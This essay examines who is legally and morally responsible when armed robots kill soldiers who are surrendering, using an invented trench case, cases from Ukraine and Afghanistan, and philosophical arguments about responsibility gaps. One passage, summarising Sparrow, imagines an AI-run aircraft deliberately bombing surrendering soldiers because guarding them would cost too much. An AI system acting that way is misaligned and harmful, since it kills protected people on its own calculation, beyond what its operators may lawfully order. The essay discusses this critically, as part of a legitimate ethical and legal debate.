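A robot may be unable to take anyone prisoner, and armies have used a similar problem to justify killing. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. That advice was very probably wrong. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an army to release prisoners it cannot evacuate because of unusual combat conditions, and to take feasible precautions for their safety.

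Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute divide surrender into an attempt, a period in which the captor processes it, and completion, with different limits on force at each stage. Machines have handled at least parts of this process. Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a US Navy drone in 1991. According to 404 Media, Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme has used drones to arrange Russian surrenders, with video instructions for soldiers. Early in 2023, Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* examined the legal and practical problems of surrendering to drones.

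Soldiers have since surrendered to ground robots as well as to drones. *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (Euromaidan Press) describes a video from the Ukrainian maker DevDroid in which three Russians approach an armed robot one at a time, remove their gear and lie down beside it. The outlet calls the robot autonomous, but the video cannot establish whether a person was controlling the gun. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians during Operation Vivaldi, using armoured carriers packed with explosives as well as robots. The ground robots were remotely controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026). These cases are evidence that soldiers can surrender to a person who is watching through a robot,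 but not that software can recognise a surrender without that person.

Investigators also need to check early accounts. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) bases its report of the July 2025 capture of a Russian position on the brigade's own announcement. The commander, Zinkevych, later told Kottasová and colleagues that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired". But the brigade's post, quoted by Defense One (2026), describes exploding drones and robots attacking the position, and drones leading away the Russians "who survived". Both accounts could be true if nobody fired a gun. Investigators would still need the footage to establish who died and whether they had already tried to surrender.

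A soldier may not know that the captor is a machine. A Ukrainian training officer says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) that Russians who heard a machine gun nearby gave up without realising that a robot was firing it. A soldier who makes this mistake may shout instead of coming into view, which offers no protection if the robot has no microphone or nobody is listening. In an all-robot attack like the one near Lyman that Axe reported, the defenders would have had only robots to surrender to.

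A robot's operator can usually wait longer before firing than an infantry soldier can. A soldier facing a man with his hands up has to consider that the man may be hiding a grenade. If the man is facing a robot instead, the army risks losing only a machine, so the possibility of a false surrender is a much weaker reason to fire. That reason is stronger if soldiers are close behind the robot.

It is less clear whether an army may send in an unsupervised robot that cannot recognise surrender. Additional Protocol I forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Armies may lawfully fire artillery at a trench, even though a shell cannot recognise surrender either. But a shell explodes seconds after it arrives, while a robot can face the same soldiers for two hours, which gives them a real chance to give up. If nobody has arranged a way to accept their surrender, an attack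 with robots comes much closer to a refusal to take prisoners.

### The corporal and the captain

A war crime normally requires forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack a person wilfully and "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat", meaning out of the fight. The ICC similarly requires that the attacker was aware of the facts that made the victim hors de combat. The corporal did not see the men until they were dead, so he almost certainly committed no war crime.

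Even if the corporal had seen them, a prosecutor would face another problem, because the corporal did not fire the gun but only failed to stop it. Bo and colleagues find that the law on this is unsettled. Some countries punish a person who commits a war crime by failing to act, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule. An operator who deliberately watches a robot kill prisoners might therefore be convicted in one country but not at the ICC. This is a serious weakness in the law, because the whole job of a human on the loop is to intervene.

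The captain's order to attack enemy soldiers was lawful. To convict the captain personally, a court would have to find that the captain intended to kill people who were surrendering or knew that the attack would kill them. Knowledge includes being practically certain of a result without wanting it. If the enemy had radioed that everyone in the trench would come out at 6:12, and the captain knew that the software fired at raised hands, the captain would meet that test by sending the robots in.

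Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is much harder to prosecute. Bo and colleagues explain that recklessness counts as a form of wilfulness under the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I, but many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes it. Their examples are attacks that endanger civilians. A conviction for recklessness is even harder to obtain when the victims are surrendering soldiers, because the protocol explicitly requires knowledge.

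Bo and colleagues write that using a weapon outside the limits set in its legal review or manual can help to prove intent or knowledge. The captain gave one operator five robots, though the manual's limit was two. Because the manual did not explain the limit, this is evidence of poor supervision, but not that the captain foresaw the killing of prisoners. If the testers had added "because the software may fire at people with raised hands", the captain would have been easier to prosecute, because they could not easily claim to have been unaware of the danger. The warning would probably also have made the killing less likely.

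Carelessness alone is not enough for a war crime under either treaty. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and ordinary homicide laws may also apply. Soldiers are immune from those laws only when their violence complies with the law of war, and the killing of these three men did not comply. A prosecutor would still have to show that a careful captain in the same position would have acted differently.

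### Why a robot is not a subordinate

Command responsibility holds a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, so it might seem to solve the problem. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out its basic elements: a superior must have effective control over a subordinate, must have known about the subordinate's crime or meet a lower standard such as "should have known", and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

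Some lawyers argue that a robot can count as a subordinate because a commander can send it forward, withdraw it and limit where it fights, much as with a soldier. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about all weapons, including missiles, which nobody calls subordinates. The ICC has judged effective control partly by whether a commander could promote, replace and discipline people, and investigate their conduct. A captain can switch off a robot but cannot punish it or refer it for prosecution, so treating it as a subordinate would give the captain duties that no commander could carry out.

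The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which a robot cannot commit because it has no knowledge or intent. Lawyers who want to extend the doctrine reply that the physical act should be enough, because a commander can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas machines never have a guilty mind. She is right about the law as it stands. Treating the robot as a criminal would mainly allow courts to convict the captain without proof that any person had committed a crime.

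The doctrine of command responsibility still applies to the people in the unit. If the corporal had seen the raised hands and let the robot fire out of hatred, and local law treated this as a crime, he would be guilty as the captain's subordinate. A captain who had heard him boast that he never stopped a robot for prisoners, and still left him at the controls, could then be liable. Awkwardly, the captain is safer from this charge the less the corporal knew, because it is then less likely that anyone committed the underlying crime.

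Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that commanders often lack the technical expertise to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, which makes the "should have known" standard hard to apply. This is a good reason not to expect the captain to understand the software's internal workings, but it does not excuse failing to ask what happens when someone surrenders. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes designing weapons so that commanders can understand a weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict when and where it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. The captain could restrict the time and area but knew too little about the weapon's limits.

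### Discipline, state responsibility and the maker

Military discipline can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. An army could punish the captain for exceeding the manual's limit and the staff officer for keeping the test report at headquarters. It would have a much weaker case against the corporal, who was helping one of five robots that a superior had told him to watch. Filler notes that the US Navy can remove a ship's captain from command after a negligent collision that happened while the captain was asleep. That is a reasonable basis for removing someone from command, since a captain is supposed to run a ship that is safe without constant supervision, but it would be far too harsh as a basis for imprisonment.

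The state that deployed the robot can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Bo and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for breaches of international law by any of its agents, including failures to act. The testers, the staff officer, the captain and the corporal were all agents of the state. A state can also be responsible for failing to review a weapon properly. Bo and colleagues warn that it can be hard to distinguish a breach from an unforeseeable accident, but the state's own testers had foreseen this danger, so the state could hardly call the deaths unforeseeable.

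Additional Protocol I makes a state liable for compensation in such cases, but the dead men's families usually cannot bring an international claim themselves. Their government has to bring it, and a court can hear the case only if both states consent. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

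Families of the dead had also sued the US government and companies that made the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the law did not allow such claims over combat operations. This precedent is discouraging for anyone suing a robot's maker, because Aegis was also a partly automated weapon system.

Another defence generally protects American makers from liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In the invented case, the army's own testers knew about the raised hands, so the defence would probably succeed. If the maker had hidden earlier failures, it would lose this defence but could still rely on the rule from *Koohi*. Families would also have to obtain technical evidence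 that both the army and the maker want to keep secret.

An engineer might in theory be guilty of aiding a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Bo and colleagues consider this hard to prove, particularly when many people wrote the software before the war began. Someone who changes the software during the war, knowing that a unit uses it to kill prisoners, would face much greater legal risk.

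### How liability changes with the facts

Each row of the table changes only one fact of the original case. The results are simplified because national laws differ.

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The corporal was firing the gun by remote control and saw the raised hands | He has committed a war crime |
| The captain told the unit to leave nobody in the trench alive | The captain has committed a war crime, even if the robots never fire |
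| The captain had read the testers' warning about raised hands | The captain was reckless, which some national courts could punish but the ICC probably could not |
| The enemy jammed the link before the men came out | The corporal is in the clear, and the inquiry turns to whoever let the robots keep firing without a link |
| The men kept their rifles and gave no clear sign of surrender | The killing was probably lawful |
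| The same robot kills another surrendering soldier the next day | The case against everyone who knew about the first killing is much stronger |

A second killing would be easier to prosecute because nobody could still claim that the mistake was unforeseeable. After the first one, the captain should stop using the robots in automatic mode, report what happened and preserve the records. A captain who sends them out again unchanged knows that they could kill another person with raised hands, but not that they will, so the charge might still be recklessness. A captain who deletes the video has probably committed a separate offence, which may be easier to prove than a charge over the killing itself.

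### Attacks that people decided

Two American air strikes show what happens when people make the decisions. Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building held by the Taliban, but had taken off without a full briefing, and its equipment for exchanging data with headquarters had failed. After the crew moved the aircraft away from a suspected missile threat, the coordinates led its sensors to an open field, so the crew picked a nearby building that seemed to match the description. MSF had given the military the hospital's location, but staff at headquarters did not realise that the crew was about to attack it.

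The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand, but nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings in April 2016, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF asked for an independent inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, which needed American and Afghan consent and never got it.

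On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military had watched his car for about eight hours and thought he was preparing a bomb attack. The Air Force reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. In December 2021 the Pentagon said it would not punish anyone.

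Humans chose the targets in both Kunduz and Kabul, yet no one went to prison for the 52 deaths. In both cases many people made mistakes, and each mistake seemed excusable on its own. The invented case has the same pattern. If the captain loses a command and nobody stands trial, the result will be much like Kunduz and stricter than Kabul. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of accountability must therefore show that these weapons would make this record worse.

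Human-robot teams might reduce human responsibility when the victims are soldiers trying to surrender. The robot is best compared with the infantry soldier it replaced, who would have seen the raised hands from a few metres away. Soldiers do shoot prisoners. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that, since early December 2023, Russian forces had apparently executed at least 15 Ukrainian soldiers who were trying to surrender. Many such killings go unpunished, but the law is clear and courts can apply it. In November 2025, a Ukrainian court sentenced a Russian soldier, Dmitry Kurashov, to life in prison for shooting a Ukrainian who had surrendered.

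Replacing that soldier with the robot makes the killing legally more like Kunduz, where investigators found errors spread across many people and no one with a guilty mind. The robot will not kill prisoners out of hatred, so there may be fewer deaths, but when there is one, a court is less likely to convict anyone. The robot's records could partly offset this. In December 2024 Ukraine accused Russian troops of shooting five surrendering soldiers, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine says five soldiers trying to surrender executed by Russian military* (2024) noted that it was unclear when and where the drone footage was filmed. A robot that logs its time and position would show when and where it filmed, provided the army hands over the log.

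### A ban, clearer duties or payment without fault

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. It said that such a weapon cannot be guilty of a crime, that its commander will usually lack the necessary intent or knowledge, and that immunity and secrecy will defeat civil claims. It added that the law cannot deter future crimes or give victims justice if it cannot hold anyone responsible.

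The invented case supports much of this reasoning. Spadaro also has doubts about command responsibility, although she cites the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks the accountability gap is overstated. Kunduz and Kabul are strong evidence against any claim that the gap is new. A ban would also have to specify which weapons it covers. If it covered only weapons with no human supervision, an army could say that the corporal, with five robots and 12 seconds, was supervising them. A ban would have prevented these deaths only if it also required effective supervision.

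Filler opposes a ban and argues that any gap is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That fits this case well, since particular people assigned five robots to the corporal and left the report at headquarters. He adds that a commander who refuses to use a machine that would reduce civilian harm also bears some responsibility. But the institution that made those choices usually investigates them too, and it may prefer to blame the software.

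Bo and colleagues want states to settle in advance who must do what when developing and using such weapons, what each person must know, and how much care they must take. They also want states to share how they investigate incidents and to identify technical features that make responsibility hard to trace. In this case, a rule could require testers to send any warning about surrender directly to every officer who uses the robot. The captain would then either know about the danger or be able to name the person who failed to pass on the warning. The proposal is practical, and an army could adopt it without a treaty, but its weakness is that an army could also ignore it.

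The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a different remedy, "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Her 2016 article on autonomous weapons proposes that a state should pay for its weapons' serious violations of the law of war, even if nobody intended them or was careless. The families would have to prove what the robot did, but not what the captain knew.

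Making armies pay without proof of fault could also change how they design robots. Suppose an army expects its robots to kill four surrendering soldiers a year, and microphones and better software would prevent three of those deaths for $1 million a year. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, preventing three deaths would save $18,000, so the army would have no financial reason to buy the improvements. If it owed $500,000 for each death, preventing three would save $1.5 million, more than the improvements cost.

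Critics can reply that a rich state might treat the payments as a licence to kill, and that taxpayers would pay while the captain kept command. The state that sent the robot would also have to accept a court or commission that could order payment, and the United States did not accept even a fact-finding inquiry into Kunduz. Crootof's 2016 proposal would cover the three soldiers in the trench, since killing people who have surrendered is a serious violation. Her 2022 article extended the idea to lawful attacks but focused on harm to civilians, which would leave the soldiers out. She intends such payments to work alongside criminal law, so prosecutors could still investigate the captain after the state had paid.

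## Judging whether blame is lost or moved

In the invented trench case, a court might convict nobody of killing the three surrendering men. Someone may still deserve blame, because people can do serious wrong without committing a crime. If the captain or the staff officer deserves it, using the robot has moved the blame from an infantry soldier to someone further away. If nobody deserves it, there may be a responsibility gap. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since 2004, but usually about machines far more independent than the remotely operated robots now used in war.

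### Matthias and Sparrow

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a paper from 2004, gave the problem its name. He was a programmer before he turned to philosophy, and his argument concerns machines that keep learning while in use:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
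3. So they are not responsible for what it does.

With an ordinary machine, the manual helps establish who is responsible for an accident. If a supply robot brakes exactly as its manual describes and still hits someone, the driver was probably careless. If the brakes do nothing, the manufacturer may be at fault. A robot that changes its own behaviour in the field soon stops matching its manual, which makes the manual less useful for assigning responsibility. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

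Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's version the classic one. Sparrow imagines an armed aircraft, run by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no error in its targeting. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument can be set out like this:

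1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly answer either.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So armies should not use such weapons.

The first premise rests mainly on respect. Sparrow thinks that if nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody can be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

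The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A weapon that learns can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanders who fire artillery accept that some shells will land off target, and they are responsible for the deaths that result. Sparrow thinks it is fair to hold commanders responsible in the same way for the weapons of 2007. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but do not determine what it does. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult fully controls them but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

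He rejects blaming the machine because he assumes punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but a grieving family would hardly see that as punishment. An aircraft that could suffer in the required way would be a kind of person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

This argument does not apply to robots that people steer and fire. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects fast combat and jammed radio links to remove people from the decision. He also notes that part of the problem remains when a pilot approves a target identified by software. The trench robot is an intermediate case because it fired without approval, but misread raised hands and had no reasons of its own.

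### What a commander can foresee and control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, contrary to the assumption behind Sparrow's third premise. A commander who can send the weapon can usually also keep it back. This is a step in his argument for the more general claim that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

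Being able to withhold an order is not enough to make a commander blameworthy for what follows. A captain who sends a decent soldier to guard prisoners makes it possible for that soldier to murder one. Few people would blame the captain if the soldier did so without warning, but most would if the captain had heard the soldier threaten to do it. What the commander knew therefore matters at least as much as the power to withhold the order.

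A commander can also know about a danger without being able to predict a particular killing. Suppose tests show that a robot kills a surrendering soldier, on average, once in every 1,000 missions. A general who orders 1,000 missions cannot predict which robot will do it or when, but the chance of at least one such killing is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Matthias's second premise is true of each mission, yet the general can foresee the risk of the whole campaign and has to justify it.

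In a 2018 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, a serving US military lawyer criticizes debates about military AI for concentrating on people who do harm knowingly or on purpose, and overlooking recklessness and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). Both are common grounds for blame, and neither requires predicting exactly what a machine will do. If the general's tests had missed the danger, we would ask whether the testers should have found it. There would be a gap in Matthias's sense only if nobody knew, or should have known, about the danger.

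Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, denies the second and third premises because he thinks responsibility can be shared. A military hierarchy already divides decisions between levels and limits what each level may do. If an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, he argues, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. This is a good reply to anyone who looks for a single culprit, because a minister, a programmer and a captain may each have done part of the wrong.

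Sharing responsibility works less well when nobody did anything wrong. If the minister, the programmer and the captain each took a reasonable risk, combining their decisions does not produce a blameworthy one. A hierarchy gives each of them duties but cannot guarantee that any of them had the information needed to prevent a death.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, similarly treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and thinks shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough to locate the blame. Relying on command responsibility is doubtful because, as Spadaro argues, a weapon is not a subordinate. Wood (2024) writes that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously" responsible for the decision to deploy such a weapon and for everything that follows. Someone does decide to deploy it, but holding that person responsible for everything that follows goes too far,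 since a careful officer would have to answer for a fault the maker had hidden.

### Bridges, medicines and tolerable errors

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a deadly task to someone who lacks the competence for it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone. They conclude that those who send out a nearly autonomous robot, including senior officers and politicians, are responsible for its unjust killings.

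The comparison with a learner driver is convincing when people know the robot is incompetent, just as everyone can see that a learner has no licence. But a robot that has passed demanding trials is more like a driver who passed the test and, years later, swerves into a crowd for a reason the examiner could not have discovered.

For robots that cannot choose their own goals, Simpson and Müller use a different comparison, a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods. If an overweight lorry makes it collapse, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody may be to blame, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability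 that a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

For a military robot, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it and commanders would keep to the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs, the robot might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants it attacked, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap but argue that it does not make using the robot wrong. They therefore deny Sparrow's first premise, at least if "answer for" means "deserve blame". Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might when a useful malaria medicine makes a few patients hallucinate.

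Simpson and Müller require that the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an army of humans would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. One objection is that robots protect one country's soldiers by moving danger onto another country's civilians. To answer it, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 of them can be expected to die.

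| Policy | Expected deaths | Who becomes less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | Nobody |
| Cut the risk to 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | One million people |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the other 10 million | 10 | Nobody |

The second policy is objectionable even though it saves 29 lives, because it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others. The third benefits people unequally, but everyone gains from it. Simpson and Müller think robots that meet their conditions would be like the third policy. Soldiers who stay at home would gain most, but the civilians would be safer too.

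An army could easily apply the first condition wrongly. Suppose soldiers kill three civilians for every 100 fighters they attack, and robots kill only one. If the army attacks 400 fighters instead of 100 because it has robots, it will kill four civilians instead of three. The robots then fail the condition, although they would pass a range test that measures errors per attack. The authority that sets the tolerance level also normally belongs to the state whose soldiers benefit, while the civilians at risk live abroad and cannot vote there. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but those states are the least likely to listen to them.

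### Whether the machine decides anything

Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow's case rests on the incoherent idea of a machine that really makes a decision but is not responsible for it. In Robillard's view, either the machine really decides and can answer for its decision, which makes the fourth premise false, or it only carries out what people decided when they designed and programmed it, which makes the second false.

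Children are a problem for this dilemma, because an eight-year-old makes real decisions and we do not hold the child fully responsible for them. Also, not every fault comes from a decision. The trench robot may have fired at raised hands because its training pictures included many soldiers raising their arms to aim. Someone chose the pictures and someone decided how much testing was enough, but nobody decided that the robot should shoot people who surrender. Robillard can identify the people whose choices produced the robot, but this does not show that any of them chose badly.

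The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* concerns the fourth premise. It describes Sparrow's worry as being that nobody would be suitable to punish. An army could reprogram a robot that had killed prisoners, but Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that this may prevent the next killing without making anyone answer for the first. They also reject the comparison with companies, which courts do punish, because a fine works by making people with a stake in the company lose money, and there is nobody inside a robot who could lose anything.

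### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs, another philosopher, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when such gaps arise and why they would be bad. He is not convinced by arguments that appeal to the harmful consequences of gaps or to the rules for fighting justly. His doubts therefore apply to both the first premise and the claim that nobody can be held responsible.

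Königs is right to ask when gaps arise, and the difference between known and unknown dangers gives at least part of the answer. Whether the consequences would justify a gap depends largely on how many surrendering soldiers robots would kill compared with infantry, and nobody has those numbers. If robots killed one where infantry would have killed ten, most people would accept more difficulty in finding someone to blame. That does not fully answer Sparrow, whose premise rests on respect as well as consequences. The father of a soldier killed while surrendering has a claim to an explanation, even if nine other soldiers survived.

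Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone and the chooser is left with guilt. Suppose a unit has one evacuation robot and two wounded soldiers in different craters. Whoever sends the robot to one soldier may spend years thinking about the other. If software makes the choice, nobody has to feel that guilt.

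This benefit is real, but it covers only the few cases where either choice would be defensible. Shooting people who have surrendered is not one of them. An army would also be tempted to call many of its ordinary mistakes tragic.

Delegation may not remove the choice either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) discusses a system that sorts casualties remotely by signs such as major bleeding and consciousness. Its rules already contain judgments about who should get help before any supervisor acts. The people who wrote those rules have made a tragic choice about thousands of strangers, perhaps without feeling much guilt. Longo also cites research that found remote drone operators can suffer remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody held them responsible. Similarly, the soldier watching the evacuation robot drive past the second crater may not feel much relief.

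### Four gaps in one killing

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped to develop the tracking and tracing conditions, and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps. Longo summarises them:

- **Culpability gap:** no human can legitimately be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot explain to others why the decision came about.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens get no explanation from public institutions.
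- **Active responsibility gap:** no human is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

To see how they differ, suppose the testers in the trench case had worked carefully but missed the problem with raised hands, the captain had kept to two robots per operator, and the killing had still happened. The table lists ways the army could respond, with the third and fourth each adding to the one above.

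| What the army does | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general who agreed in advance to take the blame resigns | Closed only on paper | Open | Open | Open |
| Engineers find the cause and explain it to commanders in secret | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| The army publishes the explanation | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
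| It warns every officer who uses the robot and lets them refuse to use it | Open for these three deaths | Closed | Closed | Closed for the next attack |

The general's resignation gives the newspapers someone to name, but it does not explain anything or make the next trench safer. The army can do far more for the victims' families and future prisoners without finding anyone to blame. Although nobody was culpable for the first three deaths, an officer who uses the robot carelessly after the warning will be culpable for the next one. If the army punishes somebody but changes nothing else, it closes at most one gap, probably the one that matters least to the next soldier who tries to surrender.

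### The moral crumple zone and many hands

A supervisor does not close these gaps if the supervision is only formal. Longo, drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, lists what effective oversight requires: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The corporal in the original trench case had good intentions, a button that could stop the gun and a screen that displayed the warning, but he had only 12 seconds to react while he was freeing another robot.

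If the army blames the corporal, he is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it. Meanwhile, control has moved to the captain, who decided how many robots the corporal would watch, and to the software, which determined when they fired. The corporal is still the easiest person to blame, because his screen log contains a warning that he did not answer.

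Filler describes the same shift among senior leaders, who can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, so accountability concentrates at the bottom of the hierarchy. He says AI could be a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised instead of their own doing. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This suggests that he now sees power, as well as unpredictability, as part of the problem.

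The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials. So many people contribute to a decision that each can say, often truthfully, that their own part was small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes it even harder to identify who is responsible. Longo lists the excuses that might follow a failure. The designers might say that they built only an early version, the quality team that it met every requirement, the managers that they relied on experts, and the operator that the system acted by itself.

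In a moral crumple zone, one person gets too much of the blame, while in the problem of many hands each person gets too little. Both can happen after the same killing, if the army punishes the corporal and accepts everyone else's excuses. In both cases somebody did something wrong, whereas in Matthias's responsibility gap nobody could have known better.

An investigator can distinguish the problem of many hands from Matthias's responsibility gap by imagining one officer who knew everything that anyone in the army knew at the time. If that officer would have been wrong to send the robots, the army had the knowledge it needed, but that knowledge was divided among different people. This happened in the original trench case, where the testers knew about raised hands and the captain knew how many robots the corporal had. If the officer would have been right to send the robots, no one in the army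 knew of the danger, and the investigator should ask whether better tests would have revealed it.

### Dividing responsibility in swarm teams

Longo wrote his report for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops teams of people and drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. He accepts that responsibility in such teams will be shared, and wants organisations to record who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Interface engineers would answer for whether the screen shows uncertainty accurately, and operators for when they intervene. Mission commanders would answer for the objectives and the acceptable risk, and managers for training, procedures and the division of roles. Longo wants each person's responsibility to match their actual ability and authority.

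This would help the corporal by making it clear that the captain, not the corporal, had set the workload. It would also fit how armies already work. Longo cites Merel Ekelhof's finding that ordinary military targeting runs through many stages, from finding a target to assessing the damage, and that no single person fully controls any of them.

Longo's list of roles is only an example, but it shows how such a scheme can fail. It has no separate entry for testers or for the staff officer who should have forwarded their report. In the trench case, the fatal mistake happened between two posts, when headquarters received a warning and did not pass it on. A scheme like Longo's needs to name who must pass information on and who must check that it arrived. Longo presents his recommendations as working hypotheses, and no army has yet shown that they lead to fairer blame.

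He also borrows a useful distinction from the philosopher Maureen Sie between people who fail because they are overloaded or lack the competence, people who break a rule they should have kept, and people who reasonably disagree with the rule. The corporal was overloaded. The captain broke the manual's limit, and might claim to have disagreed with it because it came without a reason. An inquiry that treated both failures as mere errors would probably punish the corporal too much and the captain too little.

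### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the responsibility gap with a volunteer. They agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act of war, and accept that neither the programmers nor the machine can. But they think he overlooks what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general could publicly agree, before the war, to take the blame for whatever the robots do. This would be a condition of the office, in return for its prestige, and the same person would get the credit when the robots did well. If nobody would agree, they argue, the army should not use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using them.

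They admit that this resembles scapegoating, because the agreement may be the only thing connecting the general to the killing. But they think informed and unforced consent distinguishes it from scapegoating. A ship's captain already accepts blame for what the crew does as part of the job. They also expect a general who faces punishment to work hard to make sure the robots behave properly.

An agreement can create some kinds of responsibility, but it cannot by itself make someone guilty. If you guarantee a friend's $10,000 loan and the friend disappears, you owe the money, but the theft was still your friend's. Similarly, a general can agree to resign, appear before an inquiry or pay compensation for a killing that nobody could have foreseen. Signing alone cannot make the general as guilty as someone who chose to shoot prisoners.

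A general can still deserve blame for signing. Suppose two generals sign for the same robots without reading the test reports. One general's robots kill three prisoners, while the other's by chance never encounter anyone who surrenders. Both generals took the same careless risk, but only the first is likely to suffer a ruined career. A general who read every report and asked hard questions has much less to feel guilty about, even if the robots later kill someone.

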